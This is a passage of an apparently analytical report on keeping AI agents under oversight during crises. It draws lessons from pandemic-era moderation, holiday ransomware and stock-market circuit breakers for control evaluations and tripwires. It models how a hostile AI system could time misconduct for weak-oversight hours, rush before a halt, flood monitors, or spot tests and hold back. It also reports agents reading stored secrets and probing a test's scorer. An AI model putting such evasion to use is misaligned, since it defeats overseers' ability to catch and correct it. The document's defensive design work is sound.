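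A French journalist asked Rosen whether there had been more hate speech because everyone was at home and online. Rosen replied that they needed to know its prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking the rules, and that Facebook was still working on measuring it. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, published the first estimate, 0.10% to 0.11%, but only for the third quarter. Nobody can say how much of the spring increase came from Facebook catching a larger share of hate speech and how much came from more hate speech being posted.

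Facebook also lost some of its measurements. It could not calculate the prevalence of violent images or nudity for the second quarter because it had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring it. It also could not always offer appeals. Users could still register disagreement, but Facebook's teams looked at those responses in aggregate. The company had less information about how well its automation was working while relying on it more than ever.

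This decision was understandable but probably a mistake, since measuring errors takes far fewer people than clearing a queue. A random sample of 1,000 automatic removals is enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about three percentage points. Four people could check the sample in a working day at two minutes per removal. An organisation that relies on AI monitors could reserve a few people to check samples like this in an emergency, even while thousands of cases go unreviewed.

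### Deciding in advance

A company that loses its human reviewers must accept more false alarms or more misses. Suppose a classifier flags 3,000 videos and accurately estimates the chance that each is harmful: 90% for 1,000 of them, 50% for another 1,000 and 10% for the last 1,000. Reviewers who made no mistakes would remove the 1,500 harmful videos and leave the rest. Without reviewers, the company can only choose how high the estimated chance of harm must be for a video to be removed.

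| What the software removes | Harmless videos removed | Harmful videos left up |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 90% group | 100 | 600 |
| The 90% and 50% groups | 600 | 100 |
| All three groups | 1,500 | 0 |

Adding the 50% group prevents 500 misses but causes 500 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Adding the 10% group prevents only 100 more misses and causes 900 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than nine times as harmful. A miss clearly isn't that harmful for spam, but it might be for a video that recruits people to a terrorist group, so a company needs a different threshold for each kind of harm. OpenAI chose to risk false alarms rather than misses with its 30-minute pause rule, and stock exchanges also accept some false alarms when they halt trading automatically.

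The choice is easier if a false alarm can be undone. YouTube's decision on strikes and Twitter's on suspensions both made mistakes less harmful, and a company can let software act on weaker evidence when the worst result is that a video is unavailable for a week. The same is true of pausing an AI agent if nothing urgent depends on it, but not of deleting the agent's work.

Some cases have no good threshold. A person who posts that they are about to kill themselves needs help, and they don't get it if the post is removed or if it stays up and nobody reads it. An organisation has to keep enough people available for these cases, so it needs to know beforehand which work it will protect when it is short of staff. Facebook had to reorganise this work in a hurry, although it had already started on the ranking system.

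A company using AI agents could settle these questions before a crisis, so that the person on duty during one only has to follow a list. If nobody is available to review an agent's actions, the company might let payments to known suppliers continue up to a daily limit, hold payments to new suppliers, and block changes to the monitoring code.

Such a list would face a harder test than moderation did in 2020. The classifiers did the monitoring then, and nothing suggests that they worked against the companies. Some users tried to get around them, though neither company reported that users had waited for the reviewers to leave. But a hostile AI agent that knew the list could stay within it. Random checks would give some protection, though they would still need a few people.

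### Fewer reviewers by choice

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since begun to replace reviewers deliberately. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), large language models were handling half of all requests for human review by June, and Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. YouTube's position is less clear, though its *Our Policies* still describes appeals as an important part of how it handles mistakes.

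Meta says it deploys a model only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods, and that in tests its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If that is right, losing the reviewers would do less immediate damage now than it did in 2020. But these are Meta's own tests, and averages can hide poor performance on particular languages or kinds of content. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which employees said that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. They also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. Meta disputes that its moderation is broken and points out that users can appeal.

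Meta now publishes an error rate, an improvement on 2020, but the rate depends heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post. As a share of Meta's removals, they were around one in ten in the third quarter of 2025, according to company figures reported by The Post Millennial. The Meta report also says that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives late in 2025.

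Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. That would help if reviewers became unavailable again, because the measurements could continue instead of stopping as they did in 2020. However, if the measuring model misses the same kinds of harmful posts as the enforcing model, its estimate will leave them out. People would have to label some of the sample independently to detect this.

Human reviewers are also needed to train the models. Meta's models learned from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and slang and scams keep changing. When YouTube found in 2020 that its software was removing too much, it could call back people who already knew the job. A company that has let its contractors go would first have to hire and train new ones, which is slow, especially in an emergency.

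## Holiday ransomware and tests against an attacker that picks its moment

Ransomware gangs may already wait to attack until the people watching have gone home, as a hostile AI agent might. They break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. These attacks are frequent enough for investigators to tally when they happen. In November 2026, gangs claimed 1,122 attacks, 74 of which the victims had confirmed by early December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026).

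### Three attacks in 2021

Shortly before Labor Day in 2021, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), which warned American organisations to be especially careful when their offices were closed. The advisory describes three recent attacks without naming the victims. Vumetric's news summary, *FBI, CISA* (2021), identifies them as Colonial Pipeline, JBS and Kaseya.

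Just before Mother's Day weekend in May, a gang called DarkSide attacked the fuel pipeline company Colonial Pipeline, which suspended operations for a week. Over Memorial Day weekend, another gang, REvil, halted meat production at JBS, the world's largest beef producer, which paid an $11 million ransom. Over the Fourth of July weekend, REvil attacked Kaseya, whose software lets IT firms manage their customers' computers remotely, and the attack reached up to 1,500 other businesses.

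The FBI and CISA reasoned that a long weekend gives attackers a head start, because security and IT staff are "at limited capacity for an extended time". They recommended keeping some of those staff on call.

This is sensible advice, but three cases are weak evidence about when criminals attack. The FBI received 2,084 ransomware complaints in the first seven months of 2021, and the advisory gives no count of how many involved weekends. The Colonial attack came before the Mother's Day weekend, which has no extra day off anyway. The agencies wrote only that criminals "may" find holidays attractive. More recent examples are also weak evidence, because nobody lists the famous attacks that began midweek for comparison. BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays* mentions the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which began on a Sunday, and the one on Collins Aerospace,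 which began on a Friday evening and disrupted Heathrow and other airports.

### Nights more than weekends

Companies that investigate attacks have better data. The newest comes from Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers set off 88.1% of the ransomware outside the victim's local working hours (8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday).

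Of the 168 hours in a week, 118 fall outside working hours, so if attackers chose their timing at random, about 70% of ransomware would go off then. The actual share was 88.1%, which means attackers set off about three times as much ransomware per hour outside working hours as during them.

Ransomware attackers seem to prefer nights to weekends. Sophos found that deployments were spread almost evenly across the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays. Assuming an exactly even spread, about 83% of weekday deployments happened outside working hours, compared with about 58% expected by chance. Sophos also examined 321 attacks of several kinds since 2023 and found that 37.1% began between 11pm and 3am, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

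Older figures show a weaker pattern. In *Ransomware Rebounds*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2024) analysed cases from 2023 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated. About 75% of ransomware deployments happened outside working hours, a slightly smaller share than in the previous two years, and deployments were spread more evenly across the days of the week than before. They concluded that attackers appeared "less deliberate in their timing". An earlier Mandiant study, summarised in Duo's *For ransomware nighttime is the right time*, found that 49% of deployments happened on weekday evenings and nights and 27% at weekends. If deployments were spread evenly over time, those shares would be 42% and 29% under Sophos's definition of the working week, so weekends had slightly fewer deployments than chance would produce.

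The rise from 75% to 88% does not show a trend, because the two companies have different customers. In the Sophos data, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and small firms rarely have a night shift. Both companies also sell security services, although their figures come from cases they worked on.

Vendor surveys are less reliable because they depend on what respondents remember and how they understand the question. In Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), 52% of the respondents who reported an attack said it came on a weekend or holiday. The company's figure a year earlier was 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Weekend Lull to Launch Ransomware Attacks* (2024). Criminals probably did not change their habits that much in a year. Semperis also has an interest in the result, because it sells products for protecting and restoring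 the systems that control who can log in.

The survey is more useful on staffing, since people tend to know their own rotas. Of the organisations with a security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks), 78% cut its staff by half or more at weekends and on holidays, and 6% left it unstaffed. Semperis also reports that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a round of layoffs or a similar upheaval. Those events are closer to an institutional crisis than a bank holiday is, and a former US National Cyber Director quoted in the report thinks the confusion over who is accountable attracts attackers. But the 60% figure means little unless we know how many organisations went through such an upheaval anyway.

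### Choosing the hour or merely being ready

A surplus of attacks at night doesn't prove that attackers choose the night, since they may just act when they are ready. Sophos thinks intruders now probably move as fast as they can, and the median time between the start of an attack and its discovery was three days. In Mandiant's 2023 cases, attackers deployed their ransomware a median of six days after getting in. Almost a third did so within 48 hours, which left little time to wait for a holiday.

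But a fast intruder can still wait for night. One who is ready at four in the afternoon has to wait only eight hours for midnight, but might have to wait a month for the next public holiday, risking discovery every day. This would explain why the figures show more attacks at night but hardly any more at weekends.

Attackers' own working hours could also explain some night-time attacks. *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) describes an analysis of 16,699 posts on the websites where gangs publish their victims' names. The gangs made 84% of the posts between Monday and Friday, and posting peaked in the European afternoon. A criminal in Moscow who worked from nine to six would be working from 2am to 11am New York time in summer, so he would attack many Americans in the middle of the night even if he ignored their staff's schedules. But publishing a name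 is a different job from setting off the ransomware. The explanation also doesn't fit the quietest hours in the Sophos data, which all fall between 6am and noon for the victim, because a Moscow working day would make those hours fairly busy in New York.

Late discovery could also distort the data. An attack that began on Friday afternoon may look like a weekend attack if nobody notices it until Monday and Friday's logs are gone. Missing logs were among the most common problems Sophos found. Defenders may also interrupt more attacks during the day, so fewer of those become ransomware cases. Even if attackers spread their attempts evenly over the week, Sophos would still get its 88% if a daytime attempt were about a third as likely to succeed as one at night. That is a large difference, but Sophos does mention gangs that had already stolen data when defenders stopped the encryption.

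To settle whether attackers wait for quiet hours, investigators would need to know when each intruder became able to strike and how long they then held back, which is seldom possible to establish. Some attackers probably do pick quiet hours. One Mandiant analyst described the earlier study in similar terms, saying that some "possibly intentionally" attack at night, at weekends or on holidays to slow the response. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours* notes that others tied the attack to a user's action instead of the time. So human attackers are at best imperfect at choosing their moment.

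The explanation matters for testing safeguards. If safeguards are weaker at night, their average catch rate describes the danger accurately when attackers strike at random, but it is too optimistic when attackers choose the night because of that weakness.

### Average hours and chosen hours

Suppose a company's safeguards catch 96% of an AI system's attempts at misconduct in ordinary hours and 50% in the weakest 2% of hours. Over a year that 2% comes to about 175 hours, or one bad week. If the attempts come at random times, the safeguards catch

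0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 95%.

The bad week lowers the average catch rate by less than one percentage point, and a company that tested at random times would hardly notice it. But a system that always acted during the weak hours would go uncaught in half its attempts, about ten times the average rate.

A system that was worse at spotting weak oversight would be caught more often. If only half of the moments it judged weak really were weak, the catch rate would be 73%, the average of 96% and 50%. In general, when a share *p* of the attempts falls in weak hours, the catch rate is 0.96 − 0.46*p*. Random timing gives *p* = 0.02. Any higher value comes from the system's ability to recognise a low-oversight window, so testers need to measure that ability as well as the strength of the safeguards.

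Rare windows are hard to recognise reliably. A system might recognise nine in ten weak hours but also mistake one in ten ordinary hours for weak. Because ordinary hours outnumber weak ones by 49 to 1, fewer than one in six of the hours it picked would be weak, and it would be caught about 89% of the time. For half the hours it picked to be weak, it could mistake only about one ordinary hour in fifty.

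An attacker that picks its moment has to know when oversight is weak. This is hard to know if the cause is two reviewers having flu, but easy if it is a war or New Year's Day. An AI agent inside a company may also know much more about its overseers than an outside criminal does, for instance if it manages their calendars. Companies can limit this with little effort by giving an agent access to duty rotas and the state of the alert system only when its work requires it.

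An agent's chance of encountering weak hours also depends on how long it runs. If the 175 weak hours come as seven stretches of 25 hours, an agent that runs for three hours and is then deleted has about a 2% chance of running during one, while an agent that stays in service all year will run through all seven.

Overseers may also catch an attacker during preparation. The FBI and CISA recommend searching for intruders before a holiday, since they may be in the network long before they lock anything. If an AI system has to prepare during ordinary hours, and safeguards detect the preparation 60% of the time, an attack that would otherwise succeed half the time at the best moment succeeds only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. A test that begins at the moment of the attack would not measure this protection or reveal whether an agent could prepare unnoticed.

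A company that targets the average catch rate can spend its money on the wrong project. Raising the catch rate in ordinary hours from 96% to 98% lifts the average from about 95% to 97%, but doesn't help against a system that always finds the weak hours. Raising the rate in weak hours from 50% to 80% lifts the average by only 0.6 points, but that system would then get through 20% of the time instead of 50%.

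A system might also wait until its chances improve before making any attempt. Under the decision rule given at the start, a system with a threshold of 25% would never act in ordinary hours, when its chance of success is 4%. It would act only when it was at least 46% sure that the hour was weak. Testers who watched it for months of ordinary hours would see perfect behaviour.

### Letting the model choose

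In a control evaluation, testers typically have a model attempt something forbidden, in a setting where it can do no real damage, and count how often the safeguards catch it. If the testers decide when the model makes the attempt, they are measuring the safeguards against an attacker that can't choose its moment. To test them against one that can, the testers need a long run in which the strength of oversight rises and falls, and they need to let the model decide when to act, if at all.

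Running three versions of the same test would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, attempts come at random times. In the second, the model chooses the time using only what it could learn on the job. In the third, the testers use their full knowledge of the schedule to choose the time when oversight is weakest. With the invented numbers, the three catch rates might be 95%, 73% and 50%. The drop from 95% to 73% measures how much this model gains by choosing when to act. The further drop to 50% shows how much more a more perceptive successor could gain against the same safeguards.

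Testers also need to make enough attempts in the weak hours. A thousand attempts at random times would put only about 20 in the weakest 2% of hours, and with 20 attempts, testers can measure a 50% catch rate only to within about 22 percentage points. With 400 attempts in those hours, the margin falls to about five points. To estimate the average catch rate across all hours, testers can weight the results by how common each kind of hour is.

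A detection should count only if it comes before the harm. In the cases Sophos studied, attackers typically got the data out about two hours before anyone detected them, so a scoring system that counted every detection would have given those defenders a perfect score.

### Which conditions to vary

A crisis can weaken oversight in at least four ways: fewer reviewers are available, they take longer to look at an alert, a smaller share of alerts arrives, or the automated monitor stops running. Testers can take realistic values for several of these conditions from past events. Based on the Semperis survey, they could try half the usual reviewers and none. For the delay, a person began reviewing OpenAI's September 2026 alert within three minutes, while on 19 July responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

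A published result could list its windows in a form like this, where the values are only illustrative:

| Window | Reviewers | Delay before review | Alerts that arrive | Automated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | All | 3 minutes | All | Running |
| Night of a public holiday | None on site, one on call | 6 hours | All | Running |
| Second week of a cyberattack | Half | 1 day | Half | Down four hours a day |
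| Epidemic among staff | None for a week | No review | All | Running |

A crisis changes several conditions at once. For example, a cyberattack that cuts off the alerts also takes reviewers away to deal with the attack. Each row should therefore describe a plausible event with all its effects, rather than vary one condition at a time.

Some effects also take time to build up. Suppose 30 alerts arrive each hour and four reviewers can each clear 10, so they keep up easily. If two of them leave, the other two clear only 20 an hour and the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After twelve hours, 120 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait six hours for its turn. A one-hour test with half the staff would miss most of the problem, because the delay would reach only half an hour.

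The company should report the result for the worst credible window next to the average, together with the assumptions behind it. If it says only that its safeguards catch 95% of attempts, outsiders have little to question. If it adds that they catch 70% with half the reviewers absent for three days and all alerts arriving, outsiders can ask what happens on the fourth day. The company's own staff can also use these stated conditions to recognize when they are outside what they tested. If two-thirds of the reviewers are missing, nobody has evidence that the safeguards still work, and that would be a reasonable trigger for restricting what the AI system may do.

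### Limits on the worst case

A sceptic could object that this kind of test has no natural stopping point. Testers can always imagine a worse day, up to one with no reviewers, alerts or monitor, when no safeguard would catch anything. Every system would fail that test, and companies would learn to ignore the result.

The test therefore needs a limit on which windows to include, and a workable rule would be to include any that a comparable organisation has experienced in the last ten years. The complete absence of human reviewers would qualify, because Facebook sent all of its reviewers home in March 2020, but the simultaneous failure of every monitor and phone line in the country probably would not. A developer that sets its own limit has a reason to set it in its own favour, so it should publish the list of windows before running the test and preferably let an outside body add to it.

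Beyond the line, testers can check whether the system stops or retreats to a safe state when its overseers disappear, which is simpler than measuring the catch rate. A system can pass that test with nobody on duty, provided that stopping it is safe. The objection that every system fails is then much weaker, because it holds only if passing requires people to catch the system in the act.

A system could still wait for an event just beyond the cutoff. An event that happens on average once in ten years has roughly a one in five chance of happening during two years of service, which is too high to dismiss. Any choice of windows leaves some risk of this kind, but publishing the choice lets other people judge whether it was reasonable.

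### Crises that look like tests

Models may also recognize that a simulated crisis is a test and behave well for that reason. A model might notice, for example, that the war in its news feed is implausible. Some models already think about how they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put a great deal of effort into finding out how their test's scorer worked.

How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the test is for. If testers want to know whether the model would misbehave of its own accord, recognition can make the result misleading. Suppose the model recognises half of the simulated crises as tests and behaves perfectly in those. If the testers observe misconduct in 10% of all the simulated crises, they should expect about 20% in real ones, but they usually won't know what share the model recognised. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore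 only weak reassurance, though misconduct is still informative.

A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem because the testers instruct the model to attack, and a model that knows it is being tested can still do so. But it could also hold back, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Testers can check for this by having people attempt some of the same attacks and comparing the results.

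Testers can also make many of the changes where the model can't see them. They can delay an alert by six hours, or drop half of the alerts before they reach a reviewer, without altering anything in the model's surroundings. This lets them measure how much weaker the safeguards become without staging a crisis. They need a convincing crisis only to measure how well the model recognises a window of weak oversight, and that part of the result deserves the least confidence.

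Tests during real periods of low oversight are more convincing than tests during simulated ones, and real ones occur regularly. A company could run harmless test attempts over a holiday weekend, with its normal skeleton staff and usual alerts. (Whether those staff make good decisions is a matter for exercises that test people and organisations.) The company would still need a few extra people standing by in case something went wrong. They would have to stay out of the test unless it did, because their involvement would make the weekend better staffed than a normal one.

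## Stock-market trading halts as automatic tripwires

Market-wide circuit breakers are probably the best-documented tripwires in use. If a share index falls far enough in one day, every stock exchange in the country stops trading, without anyone first having to judge whether the fall is a panic or a sensible response to bad news.

The United States introduced trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that designing halts in advance was better than relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

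### The American rule in March 2020

Under the current rule, exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25pm.

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On the 16th it did so one second after the market opened, before most of the 500 stocks had started trading. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The index then fell further, to between 8% and 12% below the previous close, but did not reach the 13% trigger.

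These details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market and done no harm. The group consisted of exchanges, advised by large trading firms, so it was judging its own industry's rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile just after the market reopened, but that the halts also brought in buyers for the worst-hit stocks. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

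The halts also relied partly on people. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped its own trading about a minute later. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. The delays did little damage, but they could have been much longer if nobody had been on the call.

### China's four-day experiment

China's rule took effect on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would end it for the day.

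On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% by 1:12pm and trading halted. It resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33pm the market had closed. On 7 January, trading first halted at 9:42am, and the market closed at 9:58am. The German broadcaster DW reported that the second stretch of trading lasted one minute. Investors were able to trade for about 13 minutes that day.

The regulator suspended the rule that night. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

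### The magnet effect

Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, pushing the price towards the trigger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how this could happen even without panic. In its model, two investors who disagree about a company's prospects trade its shares, and the market closes if the price falls to a preset level.

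Suppose an optimist thinks a share is worth $100 and a pessimist thinks it is worth $80. If the optimist has 90% of the money, the price will be about $98. But an optimist who has borrowed to buy shares can't risk holding them while the market is closed, because he couldn't sell if the news got worse. The price at closure therefore falls to the pessimist's valuation of $80. The optimist expects this, so he starts selling earlier, which makes a closure more likely. The effect is stronger when pessimists have less money, because the price starts higher and has further to fall.

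The model leaves out panic and confusion, the problems that halts are meant to solve, so it can show the drawbacks of a halt but not whether the halt is worthwhile. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds data. According to Vereckey, the researchers used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, although a market close to the trigger has by definition just fallen a long way, and such markets tend to be volatile anyway.

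The Chinese episode allows a better comparison. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied index futures minute by minute. They found sudden price jumps in 10 of 624 minutes (1.6%) while the rule was in force and 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.5%) over the ten trading days before it. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% trigger. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt. They also did not find that prices were more likely to fall, or generally more volatile, near the trigger.

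Ten jumps in four days is a small sample. The researchers also excluded everything after the first halt each day, which left out the minutes when the market's loss grew from 5% to 7%. Xiang and Lu (2023) studied both stages in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, using more than 30 million observations of individual shares, and found that the all-day closure attracted prices more strongly than the 15-minute halt.

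The American evidence, by contrast, suggests that triggers do not attract prices. Research by the exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group argued that if triggers attracted prices, the index would not have settled at various levels between the 7% and 13% triggers. This is reasonable evidence against a strong pull towards 13%, but not against a pull towards 7%, because it covers only what happened after the first halt. The effect is probably real when a long closure is near and weak when the next halt is short or far off.

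### Why the rules worked differently

The United States had already tried a rule similar to China's. On 27 October 1997, its triggers were equivalent to falls of about 4.5% and 7%. Trading halted for 30 minutes, but more selling followed when it resumed, and the market closed early.

| Episode | First halt | Its length | Closure for the day | Time from reopening to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
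| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | 30 minutes | 7% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7% | 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7% | 1 minute |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 15 minutes | 20% | Did not close |

The explanation may be the spacing between the halt thresholds. When the Chinese market reopened after its first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would keep everyone from trading until the next day, whereas in the US in 2020 a further six points would have meant only another 15-minute halt. The length of the first halt can't be the explanation, since it was the same in both countries.

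China's first trigger was also low for such a volatile market. The index had moved by 5% 20 times between June and early September 2015, according to a press report reposted in Fuller Treacy Money's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*. The S&P 500 had fallen by 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962.

It probably also helped that several American exchanges let traders enter and cancel orders during a halt and then reopened each stock with an auction, which gave buyers time to gather. Still, these were only a few days in two very different markets, and the Chinese market might have kept falling under any rule.

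### Choosing a signal for AI

A tripwire for AI agents needs a signal that a computer can measure without a person to interpret it. Candidates include the money that all of a company's agents spend in an hour, the rate at which they take a given risky action, such as deleting files or creating accounts, and the number of times they try to open systems or passwords that their tasks don't require. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July 2026 before staff began stopping them, and a limit of 50 a day, enforced by the software that stores the secrets, would have stopped them sooner. Losing the monitoring signal can also trigger a halt.

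These signals are good at catching large or fast harm. They would miss an agent that sent one confidential file to the wrong person, because sending one file is not unusual.

A simple measurement can also change for good reasons. Chen makes this criticism of the American rule, arguing that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than watch the price alone. A theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, finds that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect. Similarly, a hospital's total spending may double in an epidemic, whereas payments to bank accounts opened that week are more suspicious. But signals closer to the harm itself require more judgement from the software, which gives it more ways to be wrong.

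The measurement must also be hard to corrupt. One company calculated the S&P 500 in three data centres with no fully independent backup, which the Working Group called a single point of failure. For AI agents, the spending total should come from the bank, not from a log that the agents can edit.

### Graded limits

A tripwire can block some actions and let others continue. Some exchanges, for example, use price limits, which block only trades outside a certain range. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) describes a computer simulation in which price limits prevented falls about as well as a full halt when the two had the same range and timing. Simulated traders differ greatly from AI agents, but the result is a reason to try the milder measure first. An agent that reaches its spending limit could lose the ability to pay but still be allowed to read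 and draft. A false alarm would then disrupt less work, so the company could set a lower threshold.

Trading limits can interfere with one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of Chinese stocks that had their own price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3% of a halt.

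AI agents could produce a similar result without anticipating anything. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 10 requests a minute, and a tripwire pauses them for 15 minutes while 150,000 requests pile up. When they resume, they catch up by working at one and a half times their normal speed, or 15,000 requests a minute. If a second tripwire shuts down the fleet at 14,000 requests a minute, it will do so within a minute, although no agent has done anything wrong. The company could avoid this by setting the second threshold much higher or by releasing the backlog slowly.

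### Systems that know the threshold

An AI system that knows where a limit lies might rush to act before triggering it, as traders do before a halt, instead of staying just below it. In the first example of the decision rule, a system with a 0.6 chance of success cooperated because its chance was below the 0.75 threshold, but the example assumed that carrying on as before was worth zero.

Suppose the system expects a tripwire to halt it soon. If the halt means a short pause, the value of carrying on might fall to −0.1, which gives a threshold of 0.725, and the system still cooperates. If the halt usually leads to replacement, the value might fall to −1, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 and gives the system a reason to act before the halt. Xiang and Lu's finding about the all-day closure is similar. A tripwire that leads to a brief, routine pause gives the system less reason to act first,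 and the decision about replacement can come later, once the system can no longer act.

Traders can rush to get their orders in before a halt because the exchange reacts only after prices have fallen. If a bank refuses every payment above a limit, however, there is no advantage in hurrying, at least for payments. Limits that block the action itself are therefore preferable wherever the dangerous action passes through a single point.

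Keeping the threshold secret or changing it at random makes it harder for an agent to stay just below it. If a daily spending limit varies between $50,000 and $150,000, an agent that spends $100,000 will exceed it about half the time. The people who run the system should still know what will happen when an agent exceeds the limit. American traders came to value the simplicity and certainty of their rule after a few halts, and staff in an emergency would probably feel the same.

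Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that data from before a circuit breaker exists will understate how often it will trip, because its presence changes how people trade. A company that sets a tripwire's threshold using old logs, or a trial in which the tripwire only records what it would have done, could likewise underestimate how often it will trip.

### Tripping the wire on purpose

An attacker might be able to stop a hospital's scheduling agents without breaking into them, by flooding them with requests until their rate of action passes the tripwire's threshold. A hostile AI system might do the same to the AI monitors that watch it, which is a reason not to put the monitors on the same tripwire as the agents.

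The exchanges faced a similar problem when they chose the signal that triggers a halt. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second. The Working Group preferred to use the index itself because a burst of orders in one product hardly affects it. For AI, the most drastic halts could require a broad measurement, or two signals that an attacker would have to manipulate separately. Requiring two signals misses some real problems, so it suits halts that are themselves dangerous.

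Repeated false halts can also lead people to remove the tripwire. The Chinese regulator dropped its rule within a week, and a company that lost a day's work every few days might remove its tripwire almost as quickly.

### A thousand agents and false alarms

Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent agents, each with a tripwire that goes off by mistake on 0.1% of days. These false alarms will stop one agent a day on average, and more than five on about one day in 1,700. If checking and restarting an agent takes half an hour, one person can easily handle these false alarms.

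In a crisis, everybody's activity becomes unusual. Suppliers change their bank details, staff log in from new places and agents keep retrying servers that are down. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, the company will have 50 stopped agents and 25 hours of checking a day, possibly with half its staff away. The stops are no longer independent either. If all 1,000 agents depend on one server and it fails, they may all stop within minutes.

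The alarms also become less informative. Suppose one agent misbehaves every 100 days in normal times and the tripwire always catches it. Then about one alarm in 100 is real. In the crisis, only about one alarm in 500 is real, even if misconduct becomes ten times as common, and a tired person may start restarting agents without checking them.

Chen recommends a looser threshold where ordinary volatility is higher. A company could adapt this by comparing each agent with the others and stopping any that makes, for example, ten times as many payments as the typical agent that hour. A crisis that raises every agent's activity would then cause few false alarms. But if all the agents misbehaved together, none would stand out, so the company would also need a fixed limit on their total payments. Exchanges similarly use both trading pauses for single stocks and a market-wide halt.

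### Restarting

Stock markets reopen on a timer after a trading halt, which makes sense because closing them is costly and the exchange usually isn't faulty. But an AI agent that has been halted may still have the fault that triggered the halt. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July 2026, its agents were back on the internet the next day.

A timer could still restart an agent that reached a minor limit, if the agent returns with fewer permissions. After a serious halt, a person should have to establish the cause before the agent restarts, and no AI system, including the halted agent, should be able to approve the restart. That person may be unavailable for days in a crisis, so the company has to be able to operate without the agents, as it would if they were shut down after an unanswered page.

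Restarts need practice as much as halts do. The American exchanges rehearse their halts four times a year, but until 2019 they had never tested reopening the morning after a full-day closure. While preparing for that test, they discovered that they had different plans for when to open. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the four halts.

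## Expired certificates in the 2018–19 US government shutdown and permissions that lapse

A permission with an expiry date lapses when that date arrives, without the signal needed to trigger a trading halt. This happened by accident during the partial US government shutdown, which lasted from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019, according to GAO, the government's audit office. With no agreed budget, about 400,000 federal employees were on furlough, or compulsory leave. Security certificates on dozens of government websites expired, and nobody renewed them.

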